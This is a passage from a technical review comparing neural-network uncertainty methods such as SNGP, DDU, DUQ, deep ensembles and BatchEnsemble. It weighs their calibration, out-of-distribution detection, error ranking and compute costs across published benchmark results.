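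A temperature fitted on clean images also affects how fast confidence falls when the images are corrupted. Suppose the gap between two logits is 6 on a clean image and 3 on its corrupted version. Without a temperature, confidence drops from 0.998 to 0.953. With a temperature of 2, it drops from 0.953 to 0.818, which is about three times as large a drop. Unlike a fixed temperature, SNGP's divisor also varies by input and is larger when the variance is larger. Measuring what the variance adds would require fitting a temperature for every method on the same clean held-out images, then comparing the methods on corrupted ones. The SNGP study doesn't describe such a test, so its result on CIFAR-100-C can't separate the effect of distance awareness from the effect of tuning.

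Ensembles also raise the problem of when to calibrate. Averaging the members' predictions never raises confidence above the members' average confidence, because the largest average probability cannot exceed the average of their largest probabilities. Averaging also tends to raise accuracy. Both effects help when the members are overconfident, which is partly why ensembles of ordinary networks are well calibrated. If the members are already well calibrated, the same effects make the ensemble underconfident.

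Liu and colleagues may have run into this when they averaged ten SNGP networks. On CIFAR-10-C, the ten-network ensemble had an accuracy of 81.1%, an ECE of 0.042 and an NLL of 0.590, better than either SNGP or the ordinary ensemble on all three measures. But on clean ImageNet images, the ECE rose from 0.013 for one SNGP network to 0.039 for ten. They list separate amplitudes for single networks and ensembles on the CIFAR datasets but only one value for ImageNet. If the ImageNet ensemble kept the amplitude of its members, it would have been underconfident for the reason just given.

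Data augmentation made a larger difference than the choice between SNGP and an ensemble. An ordinary network trained with AugMix classified 87.5% of the CIFAR-10-C images correctly, with an ECE of 0.035, while the plain ten-member ensemble classified 80.4% correctly, with an ECE of 0.092. On CIFAR-100-C, AugMix raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 66.4%, compared with the ensemble's 57.6%, but its ECE was still 0.131. SNGP with AugMix reached the same accuracy with an ECE of 0.064. Liu and colleagues point out that the corrupted CIFAR images are similar to AugMix's altered training images, so the gain may be smaller for shifts that the augmentation doesn't resemble.

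### Unfamiliar images: two studies of the same tests

Both Liu and colleagues and Mukhoti and colleagues tested SNGP and deep ensembles on OOD detection with the Wide ResNet, and three of their tests coincide. The column headings give the training set and then the unfamiliar set:

| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SNGP study** | | | |
| One softmax network | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
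| SNGP | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.846 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.812 |
| **DDU study** | | | |
| One softmax network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.774 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.857 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.875 |
| Ensemble of 5, entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.795 |

The studies disagree on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the test most often quoted in this field. The ensemble's AUROC is 0.947 in one study and 0.977 in the other, where the ensemble was smaller. SNGP beats the ensemble by 0.013 in its inventors' study and loses by 0.037 in the other. The ordinary networks in the two studies differ by only 0.002, so the disagreement doesn't come from the basic network or the data.

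Part of the gap may come from the scores. Liu and colleagues ranked images by the largest softmax probability, while Mukhoti and colleagues used entropy. The two scores gave almost identical results for a single network, but they can differ more for an ensemble whose members favour different wrong classes. For example, if the averaged probability of the top class is 0.6, the entropy is 0.97 bits when one other class has the remaining 0.4 and 2.24 bits when nine other classes share it equally. The largest probability is 0.6 in both cases. The studies also differ in training details such as the learning rate and the number of epochs, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the scores.

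The range is wider when other papers are included. For the same pair of datasets, Franchi and colleagues reported 0.851 for their ensemble, van Amersfoort and colleagues reported 0.933 in the DUQ paper, and Zhang and colleagues reported 0.947. Some of these networks were smaller or less accurate, but a lead of 0.01 or 0.02 over an ensemble on this test in a single paper is still weak evidence that a method is better.

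The other two tests are more consistent. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, SNGP beat the ensemble in both studies, by 0.034 and 0.062. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the ensemble beat SNGP in both, by 0.012 and 0.010. In the SNGP study, the ensemble also led on the reverse of this near-OOD test, by 0.814 to 0.798. SNGP therefore has a fairly dependable advantage on SVHN's house numbers when the training set has 100 classes, and a small, dependable disadvantage when the unfamiliar classes resemble the training classes.

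This fits what the methods measure. House numbers differ from animals and vehicles in many ways, so their features are likely to end up far from the training features if the network preserves any of those differences. A pickup truck has features close to those of an ordinary truck, so distance gives little warning. The members of an ensemble may still draw the boundaries between similar classes in different places and disagree about the pickup. The ensemble's advantage on these near-OOD images is small, and both methods often fail on them. An AUROC of 0.81 means that the familiar image gets the higher uncertainty score in almost one of every five random pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image.

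### How far DDU matches an ensemble

Mukhoti and colleagues say DDU performs as well as deep ensembles on several benchmarks, and their numbers mostly support this. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, DDU and the ensemble are level on SVHN, and the ensemble is ahead by 0.008 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, DDU scored 0.911 and the ensemble's entropy 0.901. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the Tiny-ImageNet scores were 0.831 and 0.830. The largest difference was on SVHN with the same training set, where DDU reached 0.875 and the ensemble 0.795.

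DUQ did worse in the same study. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.937 against SVHN, below the ordinary network's, and 0.859 against CIFAR-100, the lowest of all the methods. It did not converge when trained on CIFAR-100, so there is no result for that case.

DUQ-GP, a hybrid method in the SNGP study, did train on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues kept DUQ's gradient penalty but replaced its centroids with their own Gaussian process layer, because centroid networks are hard to train with many classes. The hybrid reached 79.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.112. A later comparison lists the same two figures for DUQ, but they probably come from the hybrid, so they are weaker evidence that DUQ itself can learn CIFAR-100 than they appear to be. Liu and colleagues also found it difficult to scale DUQ to ImageNet without losing accuracy relative to an ordinary network.

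DDU differs from the ensemble in both the number of networks and the type of score. DDU ranks images by feature density, and the ensemble ranks them by entropy or mutual information, which depend only on predicted probabilities. One could separate these effects by fitting a density to each ensemble member's features and averaging the results. Without that comparison, DDU's lead on CIFAR-100 against SVHN shows that density is a better score than the ensemble's for this task, but not that a single network carries as much information about unfamiliar inputs as five.

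The type of score matters for SNGP as well. Liu and colleagues repeated their single-network tests with the Dempster–Shafer score, which uses the size of the logits:

$$u(x) = \frac{K}{K + \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, but the Dempster–Shafer uncertainty also depends on their level. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 and logits of 1 and −3 both give a softmax confidence of 0.98, but the Dempster–Shafer uncertainty is 0.03 for the first pair and 0.42 for the second. SNGP's logits shrink towards zero away from the training data, so their level should carry information about distance from that data.

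With this score, SNGP's AUROC rose from 0.960 to 0.982 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.846 to 0.894 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. The ordinary network's AUROC also rose, from 0.946 to 0.954 and from 0.799 to 0.841. On the near-OOD tests, the score did not improve SNGP's AUROC, and with CIFAR-100 as the training set it lowered it from 0.798 to 0.784. Liu and colleagues did not report this score for the deep ensemble. SNGP's 0.982 is therefore not directly comparable with the ensemble's 0.947, which was computed with a different score and might also have risen with this one.

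The Mahalanobis distance gave the opposite result. It separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.891 on the ordinary network's features but only 0.742 on SNGP's. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and SVHN as the unfamiliar set, it scored 0.533 on SNGP's features, little better than guessing. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which cancels variation that all classes share, raised SNGP's score for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 0.899. Liu and colleagues suggest that SNGP preserves background features of the images, and that these distort the plain distance. If so, a network that keeps more information about its inputs can be harder to use with a simple distance score, because the score counts irrelevant differences along with relevant ones.

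IsoMax+, another single-pass method in the SNGP study, shows that a network can rank images usefully by uncertainty even when its probabilities are badly wrong. It is trained with a loss based on the distance between an input's features and a prototype of its class. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 0.918, slightly above the ten-member ensemble's 0.914. However, its ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images was 0.525, so with an accuracy of 95.6%, its average confidence must have been only about 43%. On CIFAR-100, IsoMax+ was less accurate than the ordinary network and worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

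### ImageNet-scale tests

Detection results on larger images are rarer. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet and tested them against ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside ImageNet's classes. They compared DDU with ensembles of three:

| Score | ResNet-50 | Wide ResNet-50-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, softmax entropy | 0.514 | 0.527 |
| Ensemble of 3, entropy | 0.603 | 0.605 |
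| Ensemble of 3, mutual information | 0.624 | 0.648 |
| DDU | 0.713 | 0.731 |

DDU's lead over the ensemble on ImageNet-O is about 0.08 to 0.13, much larger than on most CIFAR tests, but the dataset favours DDU. ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so the softmax entropy of a similar network does hardly better than guessing. An ensemble of such networks also relies on these misleading probabilities, whereas DDU uses density, which the selection did not directly target. The test shows that density can catch unfamiliar images on which softmax confidence fails, but the gap is probably larger than a user would see on images that were not selected this way. With a VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the ensemble was ahead.

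It is also unclear what DDU computed here. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the class covariance matrices again must be adjusted before they can be inverted.

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a software library for uncertainty methods and used it to compare many of them under one protocol, on images without this kind of selection. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet and used photographs of plants from iNaturalist and photographs of textures as far-OOD images. They used each method's own measure of epistemic uncertainty and averaged the results over three runs. Deep ensembles were among the methods that clearly beat a single ordinary network. Posterior Networks, which derive their uncertainty from feature density, were among the worst, along with an evidential method that has no density model.

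The poor result for Posterior Networks doesn't directly apply to DDU. Posterior Networks train their density model together with the classifier and need a small feature vector, which can hurt a classifier with many classes. DDU fits its density after the classifier is trained and doesn't change the classifier. But the benchmark shows that a density in feature space doesn't guarantee good detection, even when the unfamiliar images are far from the training data.

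### Genomic sequences

The tests so far all use photographs. Liu and colleagues also tested SNGP on identifying bacteria from short stretches of DNA, where unfamiliar inputs are common because 60% to 80% of the sequences in real samples may come from species that nobody has studied. The training set contained ten bacterial classes, and the unfamiliar set contained 60 others. They split the classes by year of discovery to imitate the way new species turn up over time. The ensemble had five members.

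| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 84.4% | 0.049 | 0.487 | 0.640 |
| SNGP | 85.7% | 0.019 | 0.417 | 0.672 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.2% | 0.014 | 0.373 | 0.671 |

SNGP and the ensemble were equally weak at detecting unfamiliar bacteria. When a random unknown sequence was paired with a random known one, the unknown sequence got the higher uncertainty only two times out of three. The ensemble was better on every measure for the known classes.

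SNGP's gain over the ordinary network on the genomics data is hard to attribute to distance awareness. The network had one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer, with no residual connections, so spectral normalization could not provide a lower bound on feature distances. The norm bound of 10 was also very loose. The tuned kernel amplitude was 0.001, compared with 20 for CIFAR-10, so the variance probably had almost no effect on the probabilities. The gain may only reflect a somewhat more constrained network whose logits can't grow without limit.

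### Does the uncertainty follow the mistakes?

OOD detection measures how well a score separates two datasets, but many users need a warning when a prediction is likely to be wrong. These two goals differ most under distribution shift, because many shifted inputs still get the right label. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested OOD detection on CIFAR-10-C, measuring how well each score separated corrupted images from clean ones. DDU beat SNGP and the ordinary network on all four architectures. But an ordinary network still classifies about 79% of the corrupted images correctly, so a score that flags all of them as unfamiliar would raise mostly false alarms for someone who wants to catch errors.

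Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether a method's uncertainty is higher on its wrong predictions than on its right ones, a property they call calibration. Unlike ECE, this property depends only on how uncertainty ranks the predictions. They chose it because ECE cannot be computed from a density or a distance, which are not probabilities.

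They used two measures. One is AUROC, now meaning the chance that a random wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one. The other, rAULC, starts by sorting the predictions from least to most uncertain. Let $F(q)$ be the accuracy among the fraction $q$ with the lowest uncertainty, and $F_R(q)$ the accuracy that a random order would give. With steps of size $s$,

$$\text{AULC} = -1 + \sum_i s\,\frac{F(q_i)}{F_R(q_i)}$$

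Dividing AULC by its value for a perfect order gives rAULC, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. Suppose two of four predictions are right. A perfect order puts both right answers first, so the cumulative accuracies are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and AULC is 0.58. If the order is right, wrong, right, wrong, AULC is 0.33 and rAULC is 0.57. If both wrong answers come first, rAULC is −1.

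Postels and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on the CIFAR datasets and computed both measures on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, including the clean images and all levels of corruption. They used softmax entropy as the ordinary network's score.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, AUROC | CIFAR-10-C, rAULC | CIFAR-100-C, AUROC | CIFAR-100-C, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
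| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| Posterior Networks | 0.784 | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.603 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | 0.614 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |

SNGP was the only single-pass method that beat the ordinary network on every measure, but it still trailed the ensemble and MC dropout. DDU, which had matched an ensemble in OOD detection, was far worse than softmax entropy. Postels and colleagues also tested MIR, a density method that trains a network to reconstruct the input from its features. It scored 0.790 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.726 on CIFAR-100-C, better than DDU but no better than softmax entropy overall.

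Their explanation is that much of the information in features is unrelated to whether a prediction is right. For example, with two Gaussian classes whose means are $(-2,0)$ and $(2,0)$, an input at the midpoint has a log density of −3.8, and the classifier gets such inputs wrong half the time. An input at $(2,3)$ has a log density of −7.0, yet the classifier is right about it more than 99.9% of the time, since the second feature doesn't distinguish the classes. Ranking the two predictions by density therefore puts the more reliable one lower.

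Postels and colleagues sorted predictions by density alone, leaving out the softmax entropy that DDU uses for familiar inputs. A rule that combined the two scores might do better, although combining a simpler centroid distance with softmax confidence did not improve error detection in the ShiftGuard experiment. DDU doesn't include such a rule, so the results are a reason not to use its density alone to decide which predictions to trust.

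In the SNGP study, SNGP was much better calibrated than the ensemble on CIFAR-100-C by ECE. In the test by Postels and colleagues, it was clearly worse than the ensemble at ranking right predictions above wrong ones on the same images. A temperature changes the level of confidence but has little effect on the ranking, so these results would fit together if SNGP's advantage in ECE came largely from the tuned amplitude. This is only suggestive, because the two studies used different networks and different uncertainty scores for SNGP.

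On clean images, the ordinary network is harder to beat. Hofman and colleagues tested selective prediction on ImageNet. In this task, the model declines to answer its most uncertain cases, and the tester measures accuracy on the rest at every rejection rate. A single ordinary ResNet-50 was highly competitive. They conclude that how a method builds its ensemble matters more for this task than how it represents uncertainty. Posterior Networks again fell below the ordinary network. Averaging may therefore help less when test images resemble the training data than it did in the corrupted tests.

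### Segmentation and changing weather

Corrupted CIFAR images are small and artificial, so Postels and colleagues repeated their test on semantic segmentation, which makes a separate prediction for every pixel. One test set, Cityscapes-C, applies the usual corruptions to photographs of streets. For a more realistic shift, they generated driving scenes in the CARLA simulator. The training scenes showed four towns under a midday sun. For the test scenes, they lowered the sun in small steps until the light was poor, and separately increased the rain in four steps.

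The adapted version of SNGP applied its Gaussian process layer to each pixel's features. DDU fitted a single mixture of 20 Gaussians, one per class, to the features of all positions. DUQ did not converge on this task.

| Method | Cityscapes-C, AUROC | Cityscapes-C, rAULC | CARLA, AUROC | CARLA, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
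| Deep ensemble | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.467 | −0.038 |

SNGP and the ensemble performed almost equally on Cityscapes-C, and both did better than the ordinary network. On the simulated scenes, the most realistic shift in the study by Postels and colleagues, neither improved noticeably on the softmax entropy of a single ordinary network. Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently outperformed softmax entropy, but in their results it was slightly worse on both AUROC and rAULC. The ensemble had the best AUROC, 0.009 above the ordinary network's, but a slightly lower rAULC. MC dropout was worse than the ordinary network on both measures.

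DDU's AUROC of 0.467 on the simulated scenes is slightly worse than guessing. This contradicts the segmentation result of Mukhoti and colleagues, who compared DDU with MC dropout and an ensemble of three networks on Pascal VOC. They measured how often a network is right when it is certain, how often it is uncertain when it is wrong, and the share of all pixels that are either certain and correct or uncertain and wrong. DDU was consistently ahead on all three measures as they varied the threshold between certain and uncertain pixels.

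The most important difference between the two studies is probably the shift. Pascal VOC's validation photographs come from the same source as its training photographs, while the simulated scenes grow darker and wetter than anything in the training data. A density that helps identify rare objects in familiar conditions may stop working when the whole image changes. The baselines also differ, and the three-member ensemble on Pascal VOC was not a strong competitor because it labelled pixels no better than a single network (both had a 78.5% overlap with the true regions).

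The networks that Postels and colleagues trained also performed worse than those in the other studies. Their ordinary network reached an overlap of 50% on clean Cityscapes images, compared with 77% for the one that Franchi and colleagues trained. On CIFAR-10 their ordinary ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 88%, compared with about 96% for the Wide ResNets in the other studies. A network with more errors may also make a different mix of errors, with a larger share of confusions between familiar classes, which feature density does little to detect. The ranking of the methods might change with stronger networks, though a gap as wide as DDU's would probably not disappear.

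### Stronger constraints did not bring better uncertainty

If the single-pass methods work because they preserve distances, a stronger constraint should give better uncertainty estimates, at least until it starts to hurt accuracy. Postels and colleagues tested this by training each method on MNIST with a range of constraint strengths. They then rotated the test digits from 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20 and measured how well the uncertainty tracked the errors.

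Only MIR improved clearly with stronger regularization, with a correlation of 0.76 between regularization strength and rAULC. For DUQ the correlation was −0.83, so a heavier gradient penalty went with worse uncertainty. The correlations for SNGP (0.58) and DDU (−0.30) were weaker, and their direction is hard to interpret because a smaller norm bound means a stronger constraint. Postels and colleagues found no strong link between regularization strength and OOD detection either. They suspect the problem is that these constraints preserve Euclidean distance between images, which has little meaning for human categories.

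The results may have another explanation, because the experiment used a plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units and no residual connections. For SNGP and DDU, it therefore varied how much the network could stretch distances but didn't guarantee that the network preserved them. The experiment is a fairer test of DUQ, whose gradient penalty doesn't depend on residual connections, and DUQ showed the clearest association between a stronger constraint and worse results.

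## What each method costs to train and run

Single-pass methods match an ensemble's uncertainty only on some tests, so much of the case for them is that they take less compute to train and run. A five-member ensemble takes five times the compute of a single network. Single-pass methods avoid most of that increase, but they add overhead of their own, some of which grows quickly with the number of classes.

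### Time per prediction

Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how many milliseconds each method took per example. They used a Wide ResNet for the two image datasets and BERT for CLINC, a set of user requests in 150 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CLINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One softmax network | 3.91 | 5.20 | 10.42 |
| SNGP | 6.25 | 6.94 | 17.36 |
| DUQ | 8.68 | 6.51 | 15.60 |
| MC dropout, 10 runs | 27.10 | 46.79 | 85.62 |
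| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 38.10 | 42.06 | 84.46 |

SNGP's latency was 33% to 67% higher than the ordinary network's, although Liu and colleagues describe its latency as that of a single network. Halving the ten-member ensemble's latencies gives about 19 and 21 ms on images and 42 ms on text for five members. These are roughly 3 times SNGP's latency on images and 2.4 times on text.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The ordinary network took a third longer per image on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, though the two versions differ only in the size of the output layer. Adding spectral normalization alone raised the time on CIFAR-10 from 3.91 to 5.20 ms, even though the weights need rescaling only during training. Computing SNGP's variance should also add little time, since with ten classes and 1,024 random features it takes about 10 million multiplications, compared with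 billions for the Wide ResNet itself. A careful implementation would probably bring SNGP's time per image closer to the ordinary network's.

The ensemble's latency depends on the hardware. Its members can run in parallel because they are independent until the last step, which averages their probabilities. With one processor per member, the ensemble takes about as long as its slowest member. A single large processor can come close to this if one network would leave most of it idle, for example when the network is small and requests arrive one at a time. On a phone whose only chip is fully used by one network, running the members in parallel doesn't reduce latency.

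Running an ensemble's members in parallel may spare users any noticeable delay, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. At the speeds measured on CIFAR-10, a service that classifies 1,000 images per second would need 4 processors for one ordinary network, 7 for SNGP and 20 for a five-member ensemble.

### Time to train

Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared training times on CIFAR-10, again with a Wide ResNet. Relative to one softmax network, a five-member ensemble took 5 times as long, DUQ 3.5 times, and SNGP and DUE about the same time. They report a 3% overhead for DUE with ten inducing points, but their epoch times, 107 seconds for DUE and 103 for the softmax network, give about 4%. At these speeds, the usual 200 epochs take 5.7 hours for the softmax network, 5.9 for DUE, 20 for DUQ and 29 for the ensemble. DUQ's extra time comes from its gradient penalty.

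Total training time also depends on how many epochs a method needs. On CIFAR, Liu and colleagues got the best results from SNGP with 250 epochs instead of the standard 200, which adds 25% to the training time. On CLINC, they needed only 40 epochs, compared with 150 in the standard recipe they cite.

DDU trains with an ordinary loss and the same kind of constraint as SNGP, so a training run should take about as long as SNGP's. Fitting its Gaussians then takes one more pass through the training set.

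### The memory for covariance matrices

SNGP's 2020 version has a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 1,024 random features, each matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries. At four bytes per entry, that is 4.2 MB. The total depends on both the number of features and the number of classes:

| Features | Classes | One shared matrix | One matrix per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 4.2 MB | 42 MB |
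| 1,024 | 1,000 | 4.2 MB | 4.2 GB |
| 2,048 | 150 | 16.8 MB | 2.5 GB |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 16.8 MB | 16.8 GB |

A ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take up 102 MB, so an ensemble of five takes up about 0.5 GB. SNGP's separate matrices for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would need eight times as much memory as the ensemble.

DDU has the same problem because it fits one covariance matrix per class to the features themselves. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which puts DDU in the bottom row of the table. Computing the density also takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, roughly as many as the ResNet-50 needs to classify it. Since the matrices are symmetric, a careful implementation can halve both figures.

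Sharing one matrix among all classes avoids the problem, but SNGP then loses information about which class scores the data determine well. With separate matrices, a training example adds to the precision of class $k$ in proportion to $\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)$, so a photograph of a dog adds almost nothing to the precision of the teapot score if the network is sure the photograph doesn't show a teapot. A shared matrix gives each example a single weight for all classes, so every class score gets the same variance.

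This can change predictions. Suppose two classes have logits of 4 and 3.5, with variances of 20 and 1. Dividing each logit by its own factor gives 1.3 and 3.0, so the model predicts the second class. A shared variance gives both logits the same divisor, which lowers the model's confidence but never changes its prediction. In regression with equal noise on every output, the weights are the same for all outputs, so sharing loses nothing.

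Even a separate covariance matrix for each class is a simplification, because the full Laplace approximation also includes covariances between the weights of different classes. With 1,024 features and 1,000 classes, the full matrix would take 4.2 TB.

For DDU, as Mukhoti and colleagues found, sharing made CIFAR-100 images harder to detect and SVHN images easier.

DUE needs little memory when ten inducing points are enough. Their locations take 6,400 numbers if all classes share them, and the means and covariances for ten classes take another 1,100. The softmax layer that DUE replaces has about as many weights. But each class needs a covariance matrix with a row and a column for each inducing point. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 inducing points, these matrices would take 4 GB. The image experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues used ten classes, so they don't show how many inducing points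 a larger problem needs.

DUQ's class matrices would take about 1 GB for 1,000 classes and 512 features, and training has to update them at every step.

### Tuning, retraining and refitting

The training times above are for a single run with good settings, and finding those settings takes more runs. For the spectral norm bound $c$, Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that preserves the original network's accuracy. They chose 6 for the Wide ResNet. Trying every value up to 6 takes seven training runs, more than it takes to train a five-member ensemble. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose DUE's bound of 3 the same way, which would take four runs.

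A team may need to tune the spectral bound only once. If it trains a new model every month and the bound stays valid, a year of SNGP takes 18 training runs, including the seven for tuning, while a year of five-member ensembles takes 60. If the team trains only one model, the ensemble takes fewer runs because it has no spectral bound to tune.

The Gaussian process layer has more settings. Liu and colleagues found that performance was not very sensitive to three of them, including the number of random features. Two others control the moving average for the covariance matrix. They can affect the matrix's quality in ways that are hard to predict, so Liu and colleagues advise checking them in small experiments. Computing the exact sum in the last epoch avoids the moving average.

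Whether a method works on an existing network also affects how much training it needs. A team that already has a trained softmax classifier can use it as the first member of an ensemble and train four more. SNGP, DUE and DUQ replace the output layer and constrain the features, so the team has to retrain from scratch. DDU's density can be fitted to any trained classifier, but DDU as originally designed also needs a network with constrained features.

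When new data arrive and the feature extractor stays the same, SNGP can add each new example's contribution to its precision matrix and invert the matrix again, and DDU can update its class means and covariances. The output layer's weights still need training on the new data. If someone fine-tunes the feature extractor, the stored statistics no longer match its features, and both methods need another pass through the whole training set. DUE's inducing points need further training in either case. A deep ensemble has no such statistics, but all five networks need updating.

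### BatchEnsemble as a cheaper ensemble

A practical alternative to a single-pass method is an ensemble whose members share most of their weights. In BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, all members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ scales it with two vectors of its own:

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top, \qquad W_i x = \big(W(s_i \circ x)\big) \circ r_i$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so four separate copies have 4 million. BatchEnsemble with four members has a million shared weights plus 2,000 per member, or 1.008 million in total.

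The second formula lets a processor compute all members in one batch by repeating the input once per member. The processor still has to multiply by $W$ once per member, so BatchEnsemble saves memory but hardly any arithmetic, while SNGP and DUE save both.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, tested whether the members differ enough to be useful. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs, with four members per ensemble and four runs for MC dropout, and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table shows performance on CIFAR-10-C at the strongest corruption level and on SVHN as the unfamiliar set:

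| Method | Weights (millions) | Training time | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | Mutual information, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 11.17 | 15 min | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.893 | n/a |
| BatchEnsemble | 11.22 | 61 min | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| MC dropout | 11.17 | 18 min | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| Deep ensemble | 44.71 | 75 min | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

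BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network. Mutual information, which measures disagreement among the members, was almost zero even on images of house numbers. Training took four times as long as for a single network because Zamyatin and colleagues showed every example to every member. Splitting each batch among the members avoids the extra time, but each member then sees only a quarter of the data per epoch.

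Zamyatin and colleagues looked for the cause in small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. BatchEnsemble's members had almost identical weights and made nearly the same predictions on ordinary digits, corrupted digits and clothing pictures, while a deep ensemble's members differed in both respects. They also prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings open to a deep ensemble. This does not show that its members must behave alike, so the MNIST measurements are better evidence.

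Wen and colleagues reported stronger results in the original BatchEnsemble paper. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute the difference largely to scale, because Wen's group used larger networks and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. Zamyatin's group has not yet tested BatchEnsemble's diversity at that scale.

In the same month, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reported much better results for BatchEnsemble on tabular data and time series. They compared ten-member ensembles of small networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. To create a shift in the tabular data, they moved the rows with the most extreme values of two influential features from the training set to the test set. On Californian house prices, this raised the error of both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble from about 0.10 to 0.18, while the error of a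 single network and MC dropout rose to 0.54. BatchEnsemble also had the best accuracy and NLL on a census dataset and the lowest error on both time series.

BatchEnsemble did not always reproduce the deep ensemble's uncertainty. On the shifted house prices, the epistemic part of its variance was 0.073, compared with 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Its memory savings also matter least for networks this small. On the census data, BatchEnsemble had 7,584 parameters and the deep ensemble had 46,100, but even the deep ensemble takes only 184 KB.

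Neither 2026 study included a distance-aware network, so they don't show whether BatchEnsemble or a method like SNGP is better on a small budget. Blørstad and colleagues suspect that BatchEnsemble does worse on images because a convolution reuses the same weights across the whole image, which makes it hard for the members to diverge. They concede that this doesn't explain the near-identical members on MNIST, where the networks had no convolutions.

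## Do these methods repair a failure that ensembles share?

Saving compute is one argument for distance-aware methods. Liu and colleagues also claim that an ensemble is confident far from the training data if all its members are, and that constrained features and a Gaussian process layer remove this fault. Even if they are right, one such network may not be able to replace an ensemble, because averaging may have other benefits.

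### Networks that extrapolate alike

Suppose that two classes differ only in their first feature, $x_1$, and that the second feature, $x_2$, is 0 in every training example. In a linear classifier, the gap between the two class scores might be $4x_1 + a x_2$. Training determines the 4 but never changes $a$, because a feature that is always 0 has no effect on the loss. Each member of an ensemble therefore keeps the random value of $a$ that it started with. The table gives the confidence of a two-member ensemble, first with $a = 1$ in both members, then with $a = 1$ in one and $a = -1$ in the other:

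| Input | Same slopes | Opposite slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Like the training data, $(1, 0)$ | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Far along the second feature, $(1, 20)$ | above 0.9999 | 0.50 |
| Far along the first feature, $(20, 0)$ | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |

Opposite slopes help only along the second feature. Along the first, both members learned the same slope from the data, and any additional members would too. Even along the second feature, the protection depends on chance, since five random slopes all have the same sign one time in 16. Weight decay, a common penalty that pulls weights towards zero, removes this protection by shrinking both values of $a$ to zero. Every member then gives the distant input $(1, 20)$ a confidence of 0.98.

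Deep networks are not linear, but Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network becomes linear far enough out along any straight line from the origin. In that region, an ensemble's uncertainty depends on whether its members' slopes agree.

Liu and colleagues found such agreement among ensemble members in two toy problems, two moons and two ovals. The ovals are nearly flat Gaussian clusters that a straight line can separate. Each problem also had a third cluster, away from both classes, that no model saw in training. They averaged the predictions of ten residual networks and, for comparison, fitted an exact Gaussian process to the raw inputs. All the models classified the test data almost perfectly. The exact Gaussian process and SNGP were both uncertain about the third cluster. The ensemble was uncertain only near the boundary between the classes and confidently assigned the third cluster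 to one of them.

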